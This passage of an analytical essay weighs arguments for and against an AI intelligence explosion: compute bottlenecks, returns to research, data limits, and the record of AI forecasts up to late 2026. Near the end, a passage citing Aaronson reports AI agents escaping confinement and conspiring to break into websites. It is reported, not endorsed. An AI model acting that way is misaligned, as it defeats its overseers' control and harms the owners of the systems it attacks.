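Many things that grow exponentially at first end up following an S-shaped logistic curve. The growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the room for growth is used up. At 10% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 90% of its original rate, so someone looking at noisy data up to that point would find it very hard to tell the curve from an exponential.

The forecaster Theodore Modis used this argument against Kurzweil. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Modis argued in 2002 that a logistic curve fits the history of growing complexity better than an exponential does, and that the growth had peaked around 1990. If Modis was right, growth was already slowing when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. But complexity has no agreed unit, so both fits depend heavily on which milestones one counts and how one weighs them.

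World population is a clearer example, because there is little dispute about how to count people. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960, which Thorstad cites, projected that accelerating growth would make the population infinite in 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection Thorstad uses levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

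Thorstad expects physical limits to slow growth in AI as well. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same area takes more power, which overheats the chip, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may find ways around particular limits, but expects growth to slow while they search for them.

These are limits on hardware. A software explosion would depend on how far current programs are from the best possible ones. Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, since computer scientists have worked on them for decades. If even the low end of Forethought's guess about the remaining room for improvement is right, self-improvement will slow, but only after software has become a million times as efficient.

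### Whether intelligence keeps pace with computing power

Thorstad's remaining reason for doubt that does not involve bottlenecks is that performance tends to grow much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In every field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves in the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

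He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Anyone who thinks that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware has to explain what it means for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

However, the chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. They use Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, ten doublings add 1,000, which is linear growth. Over the same ten doublings, the odds of beating the original program grow exponentially, to more than 300 to 1. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures how good the program would be at designing its successor.

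Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. At least one candidate now exists. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in the time they take people, that the system can complete about half the time. Time horizons have risen roughly exponentially for several years, but as with Elo, nobody knows how research ability depends on them.

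Forethought avoids the problem by counting copies of artificial researchers instead of measuring intelligence. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini's post announcing the paper with Davidson objects that two identical copies are worth less than two different people, who bring different training and ideas. The reply is that if a machine duplicated Ava, a talented engineer, her copies could retrain and specialise, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter accepts that a few copies of Ava would be worth nearly as much as the same number of different engineers, but thinks that a company staffed entirely by her copies would have all of her blind spots.

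This is a disagreement about λ, which reflects how well the efforts of many researchers add up. A fairly small difference in λ can determine whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down.

Thorstad uses the same considerations against the two best-known philosophical defences. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before any of the easy discoveries had been made. Nobody denies that returns were high then, but Chalmers needs them to stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

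Thorstad argues against Bostrom that some of the reasons for expecting low recalcitrance describe real but limited improvements. A system that reads the whole Library of Congress will know more, but humanity already has that library and is not superintelligent. He thinks other reasons, such as the idea that only one software insight may be missing, restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

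Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's equation is weaker. Bostrom inferred from the steady doubling of computer performance that recalcitrance had been falling. Thorstad replies that it was rising, because the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. But recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort needed to add a fixed amount of capability, not to double it. If capability is measured in transistors per chip, it increased about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, so the effort needed to add each transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Putting the corrected figure into Bostrom's equation delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

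The argument for a slowdown therefore depends on Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware improves. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold, and the equation no longer produces explosive growth. Neither side has the scale of intelligence needed to test his claim.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

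Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and programming and 10 on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and even if AI makes them instantaneous, it still takes 10. However capable the AI becomes, the project can go at most ten times as fast unless the experiments also get faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Thorstad uses the same nine-tenths example to argue that a single step that is hard to speed up can limit the whole process.

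A tenfold increase in speed would still be enormous, and is about what Forethought expects from the initial jump. The example also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. Researchers with unlimited time to think would presumably plan better experiments and run fewer of them. The central question about bottlenecks is how far they could replace computing power with thought, and economists have a standard way of representing this.

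Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains it with a CES production function. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights on the two inputs, the function is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, each needs the other, and progress has a ceiling if only one of them grows.

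If K stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, then as L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and Y approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. An unlimited supply of perfect AI researchers would therefore make progress at most about 30 times as fast as today.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
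| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A study of American manufacturing implies roughly −0.4, and at that value no amount of AI labour could make research six times as fast. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would soon slow down again as research speed neared that limit.

Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, gives several reasons to think that ρ is closer to zero for AI research. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ tend to rise towards zero, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of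 working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking machines might manage such a reorganisation in weeks, where people need years.

Davidson also argues that research depends on experiments rather than on computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are very informative, and that researchers could not run more of those. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has been falling for a decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet software progress did not slow down.

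Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and concludes that limited computing power would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. This conclusion calls for some caution because the results in the table differ greatly even within that range. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily AI companies can replace labour with computing power. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If replacing labour is easy, the companies should have responded by using much more computing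 power per employee.

They report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ and means that the inputs can replace each other fairly well. In their first model, σ is 2.58, so there is no hard bottleneck. Their second model replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

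If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI. If σ is exactly 1, the value r must exceed depends on how much computing power contributes to research. If it accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r has to exceed 3.

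The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies spent on research. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. Because that number is an input in the second model, they say the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include employees who aren't researchers. The paper probably supports only the conclusion that the answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

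### Progress that depends on scale

In a 2026 newsletter article, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a system to a given level falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed threefold. Because ten is roughly the square of three, using the new figure roughly doubles those estimates of r and makes an explosion look more likely.

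The article then discusses whether new ideas can explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a millionfold gain, yet their designs are fairly similar. One explanation is better training data, and the other is that some innovations help more at larger scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, with different amounts of computing power. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as many operations. Extrapolating this trend to the size of the large models of 2024 gives a factor of more than 20,000.

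If this is right, much of what looks like a series of discoveries came from a few old ideas that became more useful as companies trained larger models. During a software explosion, hardware stays fixed, so that source of progress would end. This explanation would also weaken Davidson's point about the past decade. Software progress may have continued, even though large experiments became scarcer, because training runs were growing.

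The evidence is limited, since the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the conclusion concerns runs a hundred thousand times larger. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities rose in the preceding year without much growth in training runs, which better fits the explanation that the gains came from better data. The article concludes that the bottlenecks make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software efficiency within a year at about 15%. Davidson puts the chance of nearly the same event at 10 to 40%. The best-known optimist and one of the more careful skeptics therefore disagree less than their titles and conclusions suggest.

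### The supply of data

If better data has driven much of the progress, a lack of suitable data could slow it down. For mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own data. They generate many problems and attempted solutions, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on those. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that this works because the check is independent. A program that plays chess against itself improves because the rules decide who has won. A system that judges its own output by its own standards may only become more consistent, without getting better. On this view, broad self-improvement is hard because whatever judges the output would have to improve too.

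Much of research has no such check. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that skills such as choosing promising projects or running a huge computing cluster exist mainly in people's heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the work depends on a limited number of experts.

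Davidson replies that machines could learn from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what self-driving cars have required, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. If AI researchers found out how to achieve it, a few real examples might be enough in each new field. Davidson also expects money to solve a good part of the problem, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

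The example of the teenager is strong evidence that more efficient methods exist, but weak evidence about how soon anybody will find them. The two sides in the article mostly disagree about this timing. The optimists think the necessary discoveries would follow within months of automating AI research, while the skeptics expect them to take five years, twenty, or more. The skeptics' case does not imply that machines would stay at the human level, but a delay of that length would remove the suddenness that distinguishes an explosion from ordinary progress.

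### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert combines several of these obstacles in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors and expects them to become central to that work. But he thinks some of the gain is lost in each round of improvement, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

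Lambert gives three reasons to expect self-improvement to slow down. First, AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed test, but building a leading model requires balancing many goals at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stages of training lies in the final 1 to 3% of performance. Second, each extra agent adds less. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Third, people in the company still decide who gets the computers, and they will not commit billions of dollars' worth to an AI's experiment without having a say in it. Lambert considers this third effect small.

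The first two describe AI systems that people supervise. An advocate of the explosion would answer that the supervisors will be automated next, and that a system able to think of 300 good tasks a day would remove the limit. Lambert expects the machines to have the same difficulty, because copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas. This is the argument about Ava again, and it can now be tested in ways that were not possible when Chalmers and Bostrom wrote.

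Lambert also brings back Allen's complexity brake, with a passage that takes the peak in patents per thousand people between 1850 and 1900 as a sign of diminishing returns to human creativity. That is poor evidence about technology as a whole, given what people invented after 1900. His better point is that the bottom of every S-curve feels like an exponential. He sees recent AI progress as a series of such curves, with larger models in 2023, models that reason for longer in 2025, and AI-assisted engineering in 2026. He doubts that AI systems will find the next curve by themselves, which would take a new kind of idea rather than a better version of an old one. If they did, the series could continue for a long time, as a similar series did for computer hardware.

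### Experiments that could decide the matter

Most of the numbers in this debate come from records that companies and researchers kept for purposes other than measuring r or ρ. Several experiments would measure them better. For example, a company could randomly assign very different computing budgets to similar research teams and compare how much each team improves its software. If the teams with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, ρ would be close to zero or above it. If they made about a tenth as much, the skeptics would be right that computing power is a bottleneck.

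Epoch AI proposes repeating the comparison of old and new designs with much more computing power, to test whether the gains keep growing with scale, and removing one innovation at a time to measure how much each contributes. It also wants estimates of progress in the later stages of training, for which there is almost no public data. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) suggests tracking measurable quantities, such as electrical power, data bandwidth and benchmark scores, to see whether growth would become infinite in finite time or is merely very fast.

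Experiments on small models may miss effects that appear only in large ones, and a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, which only a handful of companies can afford.

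## The argument that singularity forecasts overestimate technology

People have been forecasting human-level machines since the 1950s, and for most of that time the machines failed to arrive when the forecasters expected them. The overestimation argument uses this history against today's forecasts. Someone can accept it without any view about computing power or returns to research, just as a homeowner whose last six builders finished late can expect the seventh to be late without inspecting the plans. The argument runs:

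1. Forecasts of superintelligence and of a singularity have usually been too early or too grand.
2. The causes of those errors are still at work.
3. So people should discount present forecasts of the same kind.

A reader who cannot find the flaw in an equation for explosive growth can still ask how often similar forecasts have come true, which gives some protection against reasoning that looks sound but isn't. But the conclusion is vague, because a discount could move a date back by five years or by five hundred. Discounting a forecast also doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible.

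### The dated forecasts

The best-known forecasts come from Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The historian Henry Adams made a much older forecast. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), Adams extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to a law of acceleration that covered thought, and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

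| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Near-infinite rate of progress by 2025 | Missed |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | Took 40 years |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machines by 2010 | Missed; in 1998 he changed the date to 2040 |
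| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machines by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |

Good's forecast looks less reliable over time, because his central date moved 15 years later between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. These figures come from Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the original sources of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

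Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate the early hype. A much-quoted 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The article was unreliable in other ways too. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as fit to roam the Moon for months. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% expected it to take more than 50.

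But Muehlhauser is probably too generous to Simon. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those that require handling rough surroundings, and Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level machines. But people could have a comparative advantage even if machines did every job better, because they would only need to be less outclassed in some jobs than in others. Simon predicted that machines would be technically capable of any human work by 1980, and they were not.

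Moravec's 1988 forecast extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match the brain. Hardware did keep improving at roughly the rate he needed, but the forecast failed because nobody in 2010 knew how to write the software.

The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s, and some later ones, therefore have a bad record. The two forecasts most closely tied to the singularity, Vinge's and Kurzweil's, still have at least two years left. Vinge made his when human-level AI was unfashionable, and a transition in the late 2020s would make him one of the better technology forecasters of the last century.

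### A study of 95 predictions

A handful of famous examples can mislead, because people remember the embarrassing ones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 published predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it a 50% probability.

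The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, but they also clustered. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions.

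Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reports that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups, as experts when they relied on intuition and as non-experts when they gave reasons. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

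Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse, but they suggest that the groups differ, and that other AI researchers were less likely to choose dates in that range than futurists or researchers working on human-level AI.

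The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a version of this database came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who collected the data worked for an institute close to the last two groups, and may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

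A further difficulty would remain even in a perfect database. Before human-level AI arrives, we would see a long run of premature forecasts even if forecasters had no tendency to overestimate. Suppose it will arrive in 2040, and that in 1990 a hundred people guess the date without bias, half too early and half too late. In 2030, every guess whose date has passed will have been too early, and the dates of the late guesses will still be in the future.

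Lists of failed forecasts are an extreme case of selection bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 23 forecasters whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, and all but one had expected too much too soon. Keenable chose them because they missed, so the list cannot show how often forecasters miss.

Forecasts of milestones that machines have already reached are better evidence, because they can turn out to be either too early or too late. Simon's chess forecast is one example, and it was 30 years too early.

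### Why forecasters might expect too much

Even a flawed record would justify some discount if there were known reasons for forecasters to go wrong. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker offered one, arguing that being able to picture a future does nothing to make it likely. His examples were the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars imagined in his childhood, none of which arrived. He added that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". These are good objections to forecasts that rest only on a vivid scenario or, like Moravec's in 1988, on a hardware curve. They have less force against an argument with stated premises, such as Chalmers's, because a critic can and should say which premise is false.

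Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, described seven common errors in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). One is to infer general competence from performance at a single task. If a person can describe a photograph of people playing frisbee, we can assume they know roughly how big a frisbee is and whether it is edible, but we cannot assume this of a program. Another error is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The memory of an iPod that cost about $400 doubled almost every year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. If that trend had continued for ten more years, an iPod at that price would have had 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had only 256 because hardly anyone wanted more.

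Brooks also warned against imagining that a new technology arrives in an otherwise unchanged world, and against underestimating how long people take to adopt it. But the first item on his list was that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. That is a reason to distrust forecasts for the next few years, but it supports those who expect large effects eventually.

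#### Kurzweil's charts

Much of the criticism of Kurzweil concerns a chart of great events, from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time gap before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink towards zero as they approach the present day.

This proves little, because anybody who lists fewer events the further back they look will get a similar chart. A historian in 1900 who listed events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier would find gaps of 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which also form a straight line on such a chart and converge on 1900. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this point in 2006 by showing that the chart would have placed the singularity at "now" no matter when somebody drew it.

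The biologist PZ Myers complained that Kurzweil had picked the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil answered with lists from fifteen other sources, whose events also fell on a line. This shows that the pattern doesn't depend on Kurzweil choosing events to suit his case, but if all fifteen authors knew more about recent history than about the distant past, their lists would all be biased toward recent events.

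Modis, the forecaster who preferred S-curves to Kurzweil's exponentials, tested the trend differently. He wrote in 2021 that it implied five milestones in the previous twenty years as important as the transistor or the structure of DNA, and that he could find none. ChatGPT came out the following year. The trouble with the method is that deciding whether ChatGPT, or any other development, is important enough to count is a matter of taste.

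These criticisms of Kurzweil's claim largely succeed, but they do not affect Good's or Forethought's arguments, because neither depends on a trend that runs back to the origin of life.

#### Hype and faith

Commercial interest is another possible cause. In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, the MIT researcher Patrick Winston recalled that when money for AI was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". AI now attracts far more money. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes technology leaders as prophets who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

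Other critics compare belief in the singularity to religion. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative" and likens Vinge, who cited a short story as an example of a very fast takeoff, to a prophet quoting scripture. Kurzweil has invited the comparison by calling the singularity humanity's destiny and by answering "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists. The novelist Ramez Naam makes a more practical objection in Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. He thinks the word "singularity" encourages sloppy thinking because people offer it as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change. He also thinks that machines smarter than people are possible, but much further off than enthusiasts believe.

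In one version of the religious reading, believers hope that superintelligence will save them from death, so they should expect it to arrive just in time. Armstrong and Sotala had enough information to test this on 55 predictions, and they rejected the theory because only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Accusations of hype and faith are about the people who believe in a singularity, not the soundness of their arguments. A salesman's interest in selling a car does not make the car bad, and I. J. Good had no AI company to promote in 1965. Motives do matter to someone who cannot judge the arguments and has to rely on testimony. Readers should give little weight to a chief executive who predicts superintelligence within three years while raising money and gives no reasons, but they should examine any data the executive publishes.

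### Powerful technology with slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor avoid most of these weaknesses because their version of the argument identifies a mechanism. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did. But they expect its economic and social effects to take decades, because better AI methods have to pass through several slow stages before they have those effects.

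Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. People and firms must then adopt the product and, finally, reorganise their work around it. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example from law: creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since testing what a model can do does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

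Electricity followed this pattern. Factories gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt factories around many small motors.

In a more recent example, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton spoke. Hinton has withdrawn the forecast. He had good reason to expect that software would learn to read scans, but a hospital that can read scans more cheaply may order more of them, and radiologists also do other work.

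#### The productivity evidence of 2026

Software development is a good test of the theory because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity*) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law can explain a gap of this size. If writing code takes 36% of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes only that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of the original time, so the team can release about 30% more. This calculation is only an illustration, since more coding activity may not mean faster coding, but it shows that a large gain in one task can lead to a modest gain in output. Downloads also lagged, which suggests that there was little demand for some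 of the extra software.

US productivity growth also looks ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to the average since the late 1940s.

This is the best current evidence for discounting singularity forecasts, but it applies mainly to forecasts of rapid economic transformation. It is much weaker evidence against forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, because productivity statistics would have looked the same whether or not a machine had proved a famous theorem that quarter.

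#### Where slow diffusion stops being a limit

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, concedes that benchmarks can be a poor guide to usefulness and that adoption is slow where safety matters. It argues, however, that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts does not imply slow adoption everywhere. A company that builds AI can use its newest system the day it is ready, without waiting for customers, regulators or a rebuilt factory. An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, would take place inside such companies, where slow diffusion would delay it least.

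Narayanan has since narrowed the claim. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The original essay was firmer, rejecting a fast takeoff and calling superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

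With that condition attached, the theory mostly describes what happens if self-improvement does not take off, so it cannot be evidence that self-improvement won't take off. The theory could still matter after a takeoff, because even a superintelligent designer of medicines would face clinical trials, and the first people to use its discoveries would have to decide to trust them.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, criticized readers who accepted the theory because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, arguing that one product release should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same standard, one impressive release should not refute the theory.

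### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also underestimated technology. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which carried ten people. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%. It has since reached about 92% in the United States, though Modis had not presented the 72% figure as a rigorous forecast.

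Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a general reason to expect errors of this kind. In 1963 he observed that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative" (quoted by Muehlhauser). Kurzweil, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), similarly says that people assume change will continue at the rate they experienced most recently. Neither observation shows that progress will be exponential in any particular case, but Shannon's is a useful counterweight to Brooks's warning about exponentials. Both biases are real, and which one dominates depends on the technology.

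#### Mathematics in 2026

The comparison is clearest in mathematics, because mathematicians usually agree on whether somebody has solved a problem. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Even on a generous reading, this didn't happen until 1996, almost forty years later, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra.

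Later experts were much more cautious. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked when AI would routinely come up with and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematical journals. The median answer was around 2060. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict a solution date. They distinguished *grind*, steady work that project managers can schedule, from *insight*, which nobody can schedule. They guessed only that the hypothesis, being so old, would probably not be solved soon.

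In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI system Claude, and a computer checked every step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among several major results from the same ten days, some of which came from a 16-year-old running AI tools on a laptop. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a year was four.

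The task in the 2016 survey required more than this, because people still chose most of the problems and, as VentureBeat notes, also supplied the initial strategies. But the median date is still more than thirty years away, so the forecast will probably prove decades too late, whereas Simon's forecast in the same field was decades too early.

The change has affected mathematicians' morale as well as their forecasts. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) describes both fascination and unease about advances that would once have brought only excitement.

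A skeptic can reply with Brooks's point about competence. A system that excels at proofs, which a computer can check, may be much worse at running a company or judging which experiment deserves a year's work. This is a fair reason not to extrapolate from theorems to everything else, but a weaker reason to say that nothing important has changed, since many of the same skeptics would once have called research mathematics the hard part.

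#### People who changed their minds

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named achievements that would make them pay attention to AI. These included AI agents escaping confinement and conspiring to break into websites, or AI solving the Millennium Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Aaronson thinks these warning signs have now appeared. He objects to what he calls a "shell game", in which skeptics dismiss each achievement as unimportant once a machine manages it, then name a new one.

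His complaint is justified against anyone who named a test and then dropped it. It does not apply to a skeptic such as Thorstad, who doubts that progress will keep accelerating, because solving a Millennium Problem does not show that it will.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, did change his mind. In 2006 he criticised Kurzweil for a lack of rigour, pointing out that exponential growth in technology is not a law of physics and that an exponential curve has no "knee" at which it suddenly takes off. He thought a singularity was possible, but only in the distant future. After ChatGPT and other advances, he came to expect dramatic change soon. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but Hofstadter had understood the case against Kurzweil and had helped to make it. His points about exponential growth are still correct. He revised his estimate of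 how hard the remaining problems were, and he did so without relying on growth charts.

### How large a discount the record supports

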